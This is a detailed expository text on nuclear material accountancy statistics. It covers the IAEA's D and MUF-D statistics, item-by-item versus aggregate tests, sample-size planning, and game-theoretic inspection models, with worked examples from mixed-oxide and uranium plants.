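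The inspector picks 16 batches at random and weighs six containers from each, which gives 96 pairs of measurements. The inspector also takes three powder samples per batch and has each analysed twice. On average, the operator's value is 0.00468 kg lower than the inspector's, a difference of less than 5 g per container. Scaled up, it becomes:

D = 768 × (−0.00468) = −3.594 kg

Receipts have a plus sign in D, so a negative value is in the suspicious direction. The plant may have received about 3.6 kg more plutonium than it booked, which someone could later remove without leaving a gap in the accounts.

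The variance has these components, in kg²:

| Type of error | Operator | Inspector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.621 | 0.918 |
| Short-term systematic | 1.341 | 3.020 | 4.361 |
| Long-term systematic | 1.250 | 3.644 | 4.895 |
| All | 2.888 | 7.285 | 10.174 |

The inspector's random component shows how the calculation works. The relative errors are 0.05 percent for weighing, 0.01 percent for sampling and 0.5 percent for chemical analysis. There are 96 weighings, 48 samples and 96 analyses, so the component is:

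1,536² × (0.0005² / 96 + 0.0001² / 48 + 0.005² / 96) = 0.621

Nearly all of this comes from the chemical analysis, so weighing more containers would hardly help. The operator measured all 768 containers, but only the measurements the inspector checks enter the operator's random component. The operator's random errors therefore matter more in D than in MUF.

For the short-term component, the manual assumes that laboratory conditions shift once during the inspector's analyses. Each set of conditions then has its own error of 0.16 percent and applies to half the plutonium, which gives 2 × (0.0016 × 768)², or 3.020.

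The standard deviation of D is √10.174, or 3.190 kg. The test value is:

−3.594 / 3.190 = −1.127

The manual compares this with a critical value of −3.090 and finds no significant difference. It gives the false alarm probability as 1 percent, but −3.090 is the critical value for 0.1 percent, and the value for 1 percent is −2.326. The result is the same either way, since D would have to be below −7.4 kg for an alarm at 1 percent and below −9.9 kg at 0.1 percent. If both parties measured honestly and the error estimates were right, D would be −3.594 kg or lower about 13 percent of the time.

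Systematic errors account for 91 percent of the variance. If the inspector made eight times as many measurements, enough to cover all 768 containers, the standard deviation would fall only from 3.19 to 3.06 kg.

For the whole mixed-oxide plant, which has ten strata, the variance of D is 27.304 kg² and the standard deviation is 5.2 kg. At a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the manual puts the alarm threshold at −10.242 kg of plutonium.

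### What a significant D means

If D had been −12 kg in Example 5.13(a), the inspector could conclude that the two sets of measurements disagree by more than their estimated errors can plausibly explain. The operator might have deliberately understated the receipts, but a badly calibrated scale at the plant or an error in copying the figures could have the same effect. A significant D is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself distinguish an unintentional bias from a concealed loss.

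A large D could also come from errors in the inspector's measurements. The manual describes D as an estimate of the bias between the two parties, and it counts as a bias in the operator's accounts only if the inspector's measurements are assumed to be unbiased. In this example, the inspector's errors account for 72 percent of the variance, so if both parties were honest and D was still large, the inspector's laboratory would be the first place to check for errors.

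Inspectors may also have underestimated the measurement errors. In *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) explain that inspectors often take a radiation detector to the plant, where conditions vary and the items may be uneven or unlike those used for calibration. The errors can then be larger than those calculated from the instrument's known properties, and ordinary differences between the operator's and inspector's measurements may look significant.

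Conversely, D cannot reveal an error that both parties make. The manual assumes that the operator and the inspector sample the powder in the same way, so any systematic sampling error cancels. If the powder at the top of each container is richer in plutonium than the rest and both parties take their samples there, both will overestimate the contents by about the same amount, and D will be close to zero even though the booked amounts are wrong.

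## Which falsifications does D catch that item-by-item checks miss?

An inspector can combine the sampled differences in D and also check each drum separately for a difference too large to be honest error. Bonner and colleagues describe inspectors doing both with the same pairs of figures.

The item-by-item test uses the relative difference, (operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value. It raises an alarm if this difference exceeds about three standard deviations, in either direction, for any sampled item. The standard deviation, δ, combines both parties' random and systematic errors. Burr and colleagues explain that the denominator should be the true content, but because that is unknown, they use the operator's value, which is usually more accurate than an inspector's field measurement.

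The IAEA traditionally uses zero-defect sampling, in which a sample passes only if it contains no apparent defect. One alarm is therefore enough for detection, and the inspector then investigates the item.

### The detection probability of item tests

To detect a falsification this way, the inspector has to pick a falsified item, and the measurement of that item has to cross the threshold. Suppose a stratum has N items, of which the operator has falsified r, and the inspector measures n. The chance that the sample contains exactly i falsified items follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back:

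P(i) = C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If q is the chance that a falsified item passes when the inspector measures it, the chance that i of them all pass is qⁱ, so:

detection probability = 1 − Σ P(i) × qⁱ

The value of q falls as more material is missing. If an item holds a fraction s less than declared, q is roughly Φ(3 − s/δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above its average. An empty item is almost certain to fail, so q is close to zero and the inspector misses the loss only if the sample contains no empty items. If the operator has falsified every item, the detection probability is 1 − qⁿ.

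### Two ways to take 8 kg

In this example, a store holds 200 items, each declared to contain 1 kg of plutonium, and 8 kg is missing. The inspector measures 50 items. With the measurement errors that Burr and colleagues used in their simulated store, the operator and inspector have a combined random error of 5.1 percent and a combined systematic error of 0.51 percent, so δ is about 5.1 percent.

Suppose first that the operator has taken 40 g from every item, so that each declaration is 4 percent too high, which is only 0.78 standard deviations of a single comparison. Each item then has a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding the three-sigma threshold, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 49 percent.

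Averaging over 50 items makes the same shortfall much easier to detect. The random error of the average is 0.72 percent, and adding the systematic error brings the total to 0.88 percent, so a 4 percent shift is 4.5 standard deviations. With this shortfall, D has a mean of 8 kg and a standard deviation of 1.77 kg, so it exceeds the alarm threshold of 5.3 kg 94 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that the operator emptied eight items and left the other 192 alone. The sample has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the eight, and any empty item in it triggers the item test. D does worse because each empty item in the sample adds only 4 kg to D, which is less than the threshold.

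| Empty items in the sample | Probability | Average D | Chance that D raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0 kg | 0.1% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 4 kg | 23% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 8 kg | 94% |
| 3 or more | 32.0% | 12 kg or more | almost 100% |

Overall, D detects the loss 68 percent of the time. Its result now depends heavily on which items the inspector picks. *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* (Franklin, 1984) separates this source of variance from measurement error. In about a fifth of all inspections, the inspector would pick an empty can but D would stay below its threshold.

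### False alarms

Both tests use a threshold of three standard deviations, but the item test has a higher false alarm probability because it makes 50 comparisons and the D test makes only one. An honest operator fails the item test 6.5 percent of the time and the D test 0.13 percent of the time.

Changing the thresholds so that the false alarm probabilities match gives a fairer comparison:

| | Item tests, 3σ | D, 3σ | Item tests, about 4σ | D, about 1.5σ |
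|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability | 6.5% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| All 200 items short by 4% | 49% | 94% | 3% | 99.9% |
| Eight items emptied | 90% | 68% | 90% | 85% |

At a false alarm probability of 0.13 percent, item tests almost never detect the bias defect. At 6.5 percent, D is nearly as good as item tests at detecting the empty items, so most of its apparent weakness came from its stricter threshold. Adding D to item tests therefore helps more in this store than adding item tests to D. Item tests have the practical advantage of identifying a particular can to open, while a large D shows only that something is wrong in the stratum.

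These figures are approximate because they assume normally distributed errors and treat the item alarms as independent, although the items share a systematic error. Earlier calculations for item tests assumed purely random errors, but Burr and colleagues' version of the formula allows for the shared error. Including the shared error lowers the 49 percent in this example only to about 48.

The size of the measurement error in a falsified item matters more. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula the IAEA uses, in which an item's error shrinks along with its real content. An item with 4 percent less plutonium then has 4 percent less error, so a chance reading far below the declared value is less likely. The detection probability of the item tests falls from 49 to 41 percent, while D's stays at 94 percent.

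Burr and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger errors, 10 percent random and 5 percent systematic for each party. The inspector checks 30 of 200 items. With 20 falsified items, D and the item tests each have a 17 percent chance of detecting the falsification. With 40, the chance falls to 6 percent for the item tests and 14 percent for D. For ten falsified items, they write that D does worse than the item tests, but they print detection probabilities of 65 percent for D and 27 percent for the item tests. These two numbers were probably swapped, since switching them back would fit both the comment and the trend in the other cases.

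### Can the inspector measure fewer items by using both tests?

An inspector who has already measured the items can calculate D without taking more measurements. In the store of 200, using both three-sigma tests gives at least a 94 percent chance of detecting the bias defect and a 90 percent chance of detecting the empty items. The false alarm probability is at most 6.7 percent.

Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, used analysis and simulation to compare plans with item tests alone, D alone and both together. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and D*, wrote that the IAEA's plans still assumed item tests alone. They consider D better at detecting bias defects, and they studied what an inspector gains by adding it for each stratum and whether a smaller sample could then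 reach the required detection probability.

To see where savings could come from in this example, suppose the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg, whether the operator has emptied eight items or taken 4 percent from every item.

| Test | Sample needed for eight empty items | Sample needed for a 4% shortfall in every item |
|---|---|---|
| Item tests | 50 | 173 |
| D | more than 50 | 43 |
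| Both | 50 | at most 43 |

With item tests alone, the inspector would have to measure 173 of the 200 items and would falsely accuse an honest operator about 21 percent of the time. With both tests, 50 items are enough for these two cases, although a defect of some size in between might be harder to detect. The inspector still needs at least 50 items, because no calculation can reveal an empty can outside the sample.

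The inspector can also measure fewer items by using a more accurate instrument. If the inspector sends material to a laboratory whose total error is 0.2 percent, the operator's 1 percent error accounts for nearly all of the error in the comparison, and a 4 percent shortfall is 3.9 standard deviations. One such comparison detects the shortfall with a probability of 82 percent, and two with 97 percent. Item tests are therefore weak against bias defects mainly when the inspector's instrument is inaccurate.

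Even with a perfect instrument, the inspector could not reliably tell a shortfall in a single item from the operator's honest error if the shortfall is smaller than that error. In a store ten times as large, 8 kg spread across all the items is only 0.4 percent of each. The inspector would have to average over many items to have a chance of noticing it.

### Instruments for each size of defect

Inspectors usually combine cheap measurements of many items with accurate measurements of a few. NEI Magazine describes the three usual levels: inspectors look for missing items, then weigh items and measure their radiation to find partial defects (1 to 10 percent uncertainty), and take samples for chemical and physical analysis to find bias defects (0.1 to 1 percent uncertainty).

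The 1982 IAEA manual calculates a separate sample for each size of defect. To look for large defects, the inspector uses what it calls an attributes tester, which only sorts items into defective and not defective. A portable radiation detector that confirms roughly the right enrichment is enough. If x is the average content of an item and M is the goal amount, a diverter has to empty M/x items. The sample that will include at least one of them with probability 1 − β is approximately:

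n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compare the IAEA's approximate formula for sample size with the exact calculation. For a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one of eight empty items among 200, the formula gives a sample of 51 after rounding up, one more than the exact calculation.

A diverter who knows about the attributes tester may take slightly less from each item than the tester can detect. The manual uses γ for the largest fraction of an item that could be taken undetected, and suggests setting it at four times the tester's relative error, so a tester with a 5 percent error has a γ of 20 percent. To look for these medium defects, the inspector uses a more accurate instrument, the variables tester, and judges each item separately. The sample size formula is the same, with γx in place of x.

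For small defects, the inspector uses the variables tester again but combines the results in D. The manual's method is to plan this sample for the whole plant and divide it among the strata to minimize the variance of D.

The low-enriched uranium plant receives 12,000 drums of 20 kg each. For a goal amount of 1,500 kg and a detection probability of 95 percent, the plan for these drums is:

| Defect | Missing per drum | Drums affected | Method | Drums to measure |
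|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 kg | 75 | Attributes tester | 470 |
| Medium | 4 kg | 375 | Variables tester, each drum separately | 96 |
| Small | 0.125 kg | 12,000 | Variables tester, combined in D | 8 |

The eight drums are this stratum's share of a plant-wide sample of 40, planned with a false alarm probability of 5 percent. An inspector who measured only those eight accurately would have a 22 percent chance of picking any of the 375 drums with a medium defect. The manual therefore uses the larger of the two samples for the variables tester, which is 96 here.

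At the mixed-oxide plant, D can require a larger sample than the check for medium defects. The ending inventory includes 360 containers of powder with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. For a goal amount of 8 kg, the manual's plan assigns 48 containers to the attributes tester, 3 to the check for medium defects and 12 to D. The 12 give only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the goal amount, because systematic errors make a 95 percent chance unattainable. The sample of 3 assumes a γ of 4 percent, but taking 4 percent from all 360 containers would yield only 5.4 kg, less than the goal amount.

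Tests for large and medium defects can raise false alarms when they use an accurate instrument with a three-sigma threshold, as the 6.5 percent false alarm probability in the store of 200 shows. The manual sets this probability at zero on the grounds that an inspector cannot find defects where there are none, which holds for a defect as obvious as an empty container.

Today's plans also mix instruments. Bevill and colleagues' formula allows up to three measurement methods in a stratum, and the planner uses the lowest detection probability over all possible numbers of falsified items. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes software that looks for the mix of radiation measurements and laboratory samples that reaches the required detection probability at the lowest cost, including inspectors' time, shipping and disruption to the plant.

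### Losses spread over several strata

The manual sizes each sample as if the whole goal amount were missing from one stratum. Under its assumptions, a diverter who takes a little from each of several strata is less likely to be detected in each one but just as likely to be detected overall. If a fraction f of the goal amount comes from a stratum, the chance of missing it there is β^f, where β is the design chance of missing the whole amount. The fractions add up to one, so multiplying these chances over all the strata gives β. In three trial divisions of 1,500 kg among the low-enriched plant's strata, the chance of missing everything was between 4.3 and 4.9 percent, against a design value of 5 percent.

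The item-by-item tests have to protect every stratum equally. Suppose a diverter hides 60 percent of the goal amount through large and medium defects and the rest in some other way. If β is 5 percent everywhere, these tests have an 83 percent chance of detecting the falsification. If β is 50 percent for one tester in one large stratum, the diverter can confine the falsification to that stratum, and the chance of detection falls to 34 percent.

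The calculation also allows a fractional number of emptied items, which matters in an example from Bevill and colleagues. An enrichment plant has 500 cylinders with 60 kg of uranium-235 each, and inspectors measure 44 of them. A significant quantity is 75 kg, so a diverter who uses only these cylinders needs material from at least two. But emptying almost all of one cylinder yields 80 percent of a significant quantity, with only an 8.8 percent chance that inspectors measure it. The diverter can take the equivalent of the other 20 percent from cylinders of depleted uranium, where the detection probability is 2.6 percent. The combined probability is 11.2 percent, lower than the 13.2 percent for the most weakly protected stratum on its own.

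The example's low detection probabilities come from small samples. In a plutonium example with better coverage, the probability is at least 90.8 percent for each stratum separately, but 84.6 percent if the diverter can combine strata.

### Items that differ in content

The sample size formulas treat every item in a stratum as having the average content. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) instead models contents that vary randomly around the average, and assumes that the operator obtains a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. The number of emptied items then varies from one stratum to another, and so does the sample size that the inspector needs. Norman and colleagues calculated the expected sample size as a measure of cost and the expected chance of picking an emptied item as a measure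 of effectiveness.

Suppose the average in the store of 200 is still 1 kg but a few items hold 2 kg. The operator can then take 8 kg by emptying four items instead of eight. With 50 items sampled, the chance of picking at least one emptied item is 69 percent instead of 90. To get back to 90 percent, the inspector would have to measure about 87 items, or put the 2 kg items in their own stratum and sample them more heavily.

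## How would an operator who knows the test choose to cheat?

An operator who knows the inspector's test will choose which items to falsify, and by how much, to avoid detection. Taking a little material from every can is safer if the inspector relies on item-by-item tests, but emptying a few cans can be safer if the inspector relies on D alone. An inspector who expects this may switch tests, and the operator may then change the falsification in response. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does.

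*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces this work back to 1961. Early researchers dealt with a ban on nuclear tests and paid little attention to measurement error. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, researchers turned to material accountancy and had to combine game theory with statistics.

### Choices and payoffs

The operator decides whether to cheat, how many items to falsify and by how much. The falsifications have to add up to M, the amount the operator wants to hide. The inspector decides how many items to measure in each stratum and chooses a test, which is a rule for which results raise an alarm. The inspector doesn't know whether the data are false, and the operator doesn't know which items the inspector will measure.

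*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) assigns each party a payoff for every outcome. The version below uses letters for the operator's payoffs and invented numbers for the inspector's.

| Outcome | Operator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, false alarm | −F | −0.1 |
| Cheats, detected | −S | −0.5 |
| Cheats, undetected | +G | −1 |

G is the operator's gain from undetected cheating, S is the sanction for detected cheating, and F, which is smaller than S, is the loss from a false alarm. The inspector loses something even when it catches a cheat, because the main purpose of inspection is to deter cheating. A false alarm puts both parties through an investigation.

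The amount M is fixed. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, assume that any smaller amount is worthless to the operator and harmless to the inspector, and that a larger one brings no further benefit.

### The detection probability that deters

An honest operator faces a false alarm with probability α, so the expected payoff from honesty is −αF. An operator who cheats gets −S with probability 1 − β, the detection probability, and G with probability β. Cheating is unprofitable if:

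−S × (1 − β) + G × β < −αF

Solving for the detection probability gives:

1 − β > (G + αF) / (G + S)

Suppose the operator gains 1 from undetected cheating, faces a sanction of 4 if caught, and loses 0.2 from a false alarm, with α at 5 percent. To deter cheating, the inspector needs a detection probability above 1.01 / 5, or 20.2 percent. If the sanction is only 0.5, the requirement rises to 67.3 percent. False alarms make deterrence harder because they make honesty less attractive, but the effect is small when α is small.

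If we ignore false alarms, the same condition implies that a detection probability of 95 percent deters any operator whose gain is less than 19 times the sanction. At the IAEA manual's mixed-oxide plant, D has a standard deviation of 5.2 kg. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, D detects 8 kg of hidden plutonium about 45 percent of the time. That deters only an operator whose gain is less than about 0.8 times the sanction.

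### Splitting the game in two

Avenhaus and Zamir split the full game into two smaller ones. The full game looks unmanageable because the inspector has infinitely many possible tests and the operator has infinitely many ways to divide M.

In the inner game, the operator has already decided to cheat and the inspector's false alarm probability, α, is fixed. The operator wants the non-detection probability, β, to be as high as possible and the inspector wants it to be as low as possible, so the game is zero-sum. Its solution gives the lowest β that the inspector can guarantee however the operator falsifies the data. Solving the game for every α gives a curve, β(α), which falls from 1 when the inspector never raises an alarm to 0 when the inspector always does.

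In the outer game, the inspector chooses α and the operator chooses a probability of cheating. If α is low, detection is unlikely and cheating pays. If α is high, honesty pays, but the inspector investigates many innocent operators. The solution is the α at which the operator is exactly indifferent between cheating and honesty:

1 − β(α) = (G + αF) / (G + S)

The sanction therefore affects how strict the test has to be. The table shows the result for D at the mixed-oxide plant, with 8 kg hidden, a gain of 1 and a false alarm cost of 0.2.

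| Sanction | Detection probability needed | False alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 15% |
| 1 | 51% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.25% |

If the sanctions are weak, the inspector can make up for them only by accusing more honest operators or by measuring better.

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as a statistical test whose data an opponent can manipulate. They solve two cases, material accountancy and data verification.

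### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

To solve the inner game, the inspector needs the best test for a given false alarm probability. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to find this test for two precisely stated possibilities, such as an honest operator and one who overstates every can by 40 g.

For each possible set of measurements, the inspector computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those measurements if the operator cheated divided by their probability if the operator was honest. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold has at least as high a detection probability as any other test with the same false alarm probability.

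The reason is that each set of results that triggers an alarm adds to both the false alarm probability and the detection probability. The inspector maximizes the detection probability by starting with the results that add the most detection probability per unit of false alarm probability, and continuing until the total false alarm probability reaches α.

Now suppose the operator overstates every item in a stratum by the same amount μ. Let z₁ to zₙ be the differences between the operator's and the inspector's values, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The differences average zero if the operator is honest and μ if the operator cheats. Dividing the two normal densities gives:

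likelihood ratio = exp( μ × (z₁ + … + zₙ) / σ² − n × μ² / (2σ²) )

The formula depends on the measurements only through their sum, and the ratio increases with that sum. A threshold for the ratio is therefore equivalent to a threshold for the sum, or for D, which is the sum multiplied by N/n. The inspector doesn't need to know μ, because the threshold depends only on how D scatters when the operator is honest. A systematic error shared by all the items changes the threshold, but the test still uses D because every item still has the same weight.

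For example, suppose an inspector measures all five cans in a small store, σ is 50 g, and he suspects that every can is 40 g short. The differences might be 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 g, or 200 g for one can and zero for the others. Both sets add up to 200 g, and both are about five times as probable if every can is 40 g short as they are if the operator is honest.

The inspector may instead suspect that one can is 200 g short, without knowing which one. The set with one large difference is then about 600 times as probable if that suspicion is right as if the operator is honest, while the set with five moderate differences is about 70 times less probable. So the best test depends on how the operator cheats, and D is best when the operator falsifies every item by the same amount.

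### Why the operator cannot exploit D when the inspector measures everything

If the inspector measures every item, D has the same average, M, and the same scatter however the operator divides the falsification among the items, so that choice can't reduce D's detection probability. If the operator divides M equally among items with equal errors, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the inspector can't do better than D.

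The two choices form a saddle point, meaning that neither party can improve by changing only its own choice. Knowing the test therefore does not help the operator. Emptying a single can would not make D less likely to raise an alarm, and it would let the inspector do better with another test.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, extended this result to a plant with many strata and a limited inspection effort. If the operator falsifies every item and uses the same amount throughout each stratum, D is the best test. Others had proposed D earlier on heuristic grounds. The inspector's best sample for stratum i is proportional to:

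Nᵢ × σᵢ / √cᵢ

Here σᵢ is the random error of one comparison and cᵢ is the effort one measurement takes. Suppose one stratum has 1,000 drums with an error of 50 g, and another has 200 cans with an error of 100 g. If drums and cans take the same effort to measure, the inspector should split 70 measurements into 50 drums and 20 cans. If a can takes four times as much effort as a drum, the inspector should measure one can for every five drums.

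The operator's best response is to falsify more where the measurement errors are large. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated this for the highly enriched uranium in a fuel plant run by the company NUKEM at Hanau in Germany. With radiation measurements alone, an operator who wanted to hide 35 kg of uranium-235 would put about 29 kg into a stratum of 2,539 items of intermediate products. Each item held 132 g on average and would be about 11 g short. The instrument used for these items had a random error of 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the scanner used for finished fuel plates.

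They also found that the solution is the same whichever party chooses first. An operator who learns the sample sizes in advance gains nothing, as long as the items are still selected randomly and secretly.

### Many small falsifications or a few large ones

When the inspector measures only a sample and the operator falsifies just some of the items, the average of D is still M, but the luck of the draw makes D scatter more widely. If T is the alarm threshold and s is the standard deviation of D under the falsification, the detection probability is roughly:

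1 − β = Φ( (M − T) / s )

More scatter helps the operator when M is larger than T, because D then exceeds the threshold on average and scatter brings more results below it. When M is smaller than T, more scatter pushes more results above the threshold. An operator who faces only the D test therefore prefers to falsify everything slightly when the detection probability is below 50 percent, and to falsify fewer items by larger amounts when it is above 50 percent. Avenhaus and colleagues reported this switch in 1983. They compare the operator who makes large falsifications to a gambler who stakes everything on the inspector not picking the falsified items.

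At the mixed-oxide plant, the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm probability is 8.6 kg, so an operator who wants to hide 8 kg would do better to spread the falsification over every item. In the store of 200 cans, D's three-sigma threshold is 5.3 kg. Because 8 kg is well above that, the operator would do better to concentrate the loss in fewer cans.

The inspector has to measure for longer if the operator falsifies only some of the items. For the 35 kg at Hanau, reaching a 95 percent detection probability takes about 1,860 minutes of radiation measurements, compared with about 1,230 minutes if the operator falsifies every item.

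In the solution behind the larger figure, the operator falsifies half the items in every stratum. Falsifying half can't always be the worst case. In the store of 200, D would detect 8 kg about 91 percent of the time if the operator falsified half the cans, but only 68 percent if he emptied eight. The 1983 report also assumes that the inspector uses D against selective falsification, but does not prove that D is the best test for it.

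### When is D the best test?

Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, looked for the best test when the inspector measures k out of n items and the operator can divide the falsification in any way. Their results depend on the sample size and on the total amount falsified:

| Items measured | Total falsification | Is D the best test? |
|---|---|---|
| All n | Any | Yes, proved |
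| One | Any | Yes, proved |
| Any number | Low | Yes, proved |
| Two out of three | High | No, according to numerical evidence |

D is best for a single measurement because the inspector has only one difference to judge, and a larger difference is more suspicious. The result for low falsification agrees with the switch at 50 percent, because an operator with little to hide does best to keep every falsification within the measurement errors, and D is the best test against that strategy.

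The exception is a very small case, but as in an ordinary inspection, the inspector measures some of the items and a large amount may be missing. Summing the differences discards information about their pattern, which matters when the operator may have falsified only a few items heavily. This is a theoretical reason to use item-by-item tests as well as D.

If D is not the best test, there might be no best test at all. In some games with infinitely many options, each party can always improve a little on any choice, and there is no saddle point. Battenberg and Falkowski (1998), in *On saddlepoints of two-person zero-sum games with applications to data verification tests*, proved that a saddle point exists under these conditions:

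- One player's options form a compact metric space, which roughly means that they have no gaps or missing edges and do not run off to infinity.
- The other player has a best answer to every random mixture of those options.
- The payoff satisfies a continuity condition, so that it does not jump when the mixture changes slightly.

The theorem has been applied to data verification. Its conditions plausibly hold there, since the ways of dividing a fixed M among n items form a closed and bounded set. The inspector's best response to any mixture of these divisions is a likelihood ratio test, and normally distributed errors make the detection probability change smoothly. For two items out of three and a high total, the theorem gives a reason to look for a better test than D, but finding one takes further calculation because the theorem doesn't provide a formula for the best test.

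### Why some cheating remains

In the outer game, the inspector's best α leaves the operator indifferent between honesty and cheating. If both parties choose at the same time, neither certain honesty nor certain cheating is stable. If the inspector were sure that the operator was honest, they would stop raising alarms, since every alarm would be false, and the operator could then cheat safely. If the operator were certain to cheat, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the operator would do better to be honest. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone and the operator cheats with some probability between 0 and 1.

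Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and checking one passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors check 5 percent of passengers, the expected fine equals the fare, and passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging. If 2.5 percent of passengers dodge, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, and the transport company is indifferent too. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that habitual dodgers recognise inspectors and get away in time.

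At the mixed-oxide plant, with a sanction of 2 and the inspector's payoffs from the earlier table, the operator cheats with a probability of about 3 percent, just high enough that the inspector will accept the false alarms. This probability depends on the inspector's payoffs and also on the operator's, which determine the false alarm probability.

Avenhaus and Zamir calculated such probabilities for a game with two inventory periods, in which a false alarm harms each party as much as a justified one. When they raised the sanction from 0.4 to 4 times the gain, the probability of cheating fell from 87 to 48 percent. But the probability of undetected cheating rose from 12 to 37 percent, because the inspector raised far fewer alarms. The probability of cheating depended even more on how much an alarm harmed the inspector. It was 6 percent when an alarm did 10 percent as much harm as undetected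 cheating, and 84 percent when it did 90 percent as much. The false alarm and detection probabilities hardly changed.

### Announcing the test in advance

The inspector can avoid this outcome by choosing the test and its false alarm probability first and announcing them before the operator decides whether to cheat. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

If the announced α is slightly above the point of indifference, the operator does better by being honest. The inspector has no reason to raise α much further, since that would only produce more false alarms. Exactly at the point of indifference, the operator does equally well by cheating or being honest, but in the only equilibrium of the leadership game the operator is honest. If the operator cheated there, the inspector could announce a slightly higher α and be much better off.

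The test is almost the same as in the simultaneous game, but the operator no longer cheats. In the mixed-oxide example, the inspector's expected loss falls from about 0.029 to 0.0025. The remaining loss comes from false alarms. The operator's expected payoff does not change.

Inspector leadership works only if the operator believes the announced strategy. Once the operator has chosen honesty, every alarm is false and the inspector would save money by ignoring it. If the operator expects the inspector to ignore alarms, the announcement has no effect. Avenhaus therefore requires the announcement to be credible. Published procedures can help, because an inspectorate can't easily relax them in secret. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, write that various international safeguards systems already work this way.

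The inspector does not have to reveal everything. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, while the inspected party can count the visits already made. The inspector commits to the probability of a visit in each period but not to particular dates. This commitment keeps the inspected party honest as long as any visits remain, whereas without it that party would violate the rules with some probability in each period. Von Stengel credits Michael Maschler with introducing this approach, called inspector leadership, in 1966. For drum measurements, the equivalent is to publish the sample sizes and the alarm threshold but draw the drums at random on the day.

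### Do inspectors need to know the payoffs?

Avenhaus reports that arms control officials and political scientists have often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

The objection that the payoffs are unknown is harder to answer. Nobody can say how severe sanctions must be to equal the value of 8 kg of plutonium to a government, and that value may change with the government. The calculated probabilities of cheating are especially doubtful because they depend both on these payoffs and on how much the inspectorate dislikes raising an alarm.

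A state also consists of many players, who stand to gain different things from cheating. A ministry might plan a diversion, a plant manager might falsify records to hide an embarrassing loss, and a technician might steal powder to sell. Sanctions against the state may fall mostly on people other than the one who cheated.

Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty by using only the inner game. They set the false alarm probability by convention, take the goal amount as M, and choose the sample and test that give the highest detection probability against the falsification that is hardest to detect. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada explains that the best strategies in zero-sum inspection games depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Political quantities matter for whether the inspection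 deters cheating.

A guarantee from the inner game holds no matter who falsifies the data or why. Someone who knows nothing about the test, or who acts irrationally, can at worst happen to choose the falsification that the inspector has already planned for. The guarantee still depends on correct error estimates and on the choice of M, and it covers only the kinds of falsification that the inspector included in the calculation.

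Inspectors don't need exact payoffs to judge deterrence either, because deterrence depends mainly on the ratio of the gain from cheating to the sanction. An inspector who is confident only that the gain is at most three times the sanction needs a detection probability slightly above 75 percent.

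## What does MUF minus D measure?

An operator who takes material can conceal part of the loss with false figures and leave the rest in the accounts, where it may pass for measurement error. D responds only to the concealed part and MUF only to the rest, so MUF minus D measures the whole loss.

The IAEA manual's simple plant starts with 1000 units, receives 500, ships 800 and ends with 700, so its MUF is 1000 + 500 − 800 − 700 = 0. Suppose someone takes 100 units, leaving 600 at the end. In the table, the inspector measures everything with perfect instruments.

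| What the operator does | MUF | D | MUF-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the true ending inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Books an ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Overstates shipments by 20 and ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Understates beginning inventory by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Understates beginning inventory by 100 and ending inventory by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the last row, understating the ending inventory brings D 40 units closer to zero but also raises MUF by 40 units.

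MUF-D is 100 in every row because of how the two statistics are built. MUF adds up the operator's figures, and D adds up the differences between the operator's and the inspector's figures with the same signs. Subtracting D therefore removes the operator's figures and leaves the inspector's:

MUF-D = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory, all as measured by the inspector

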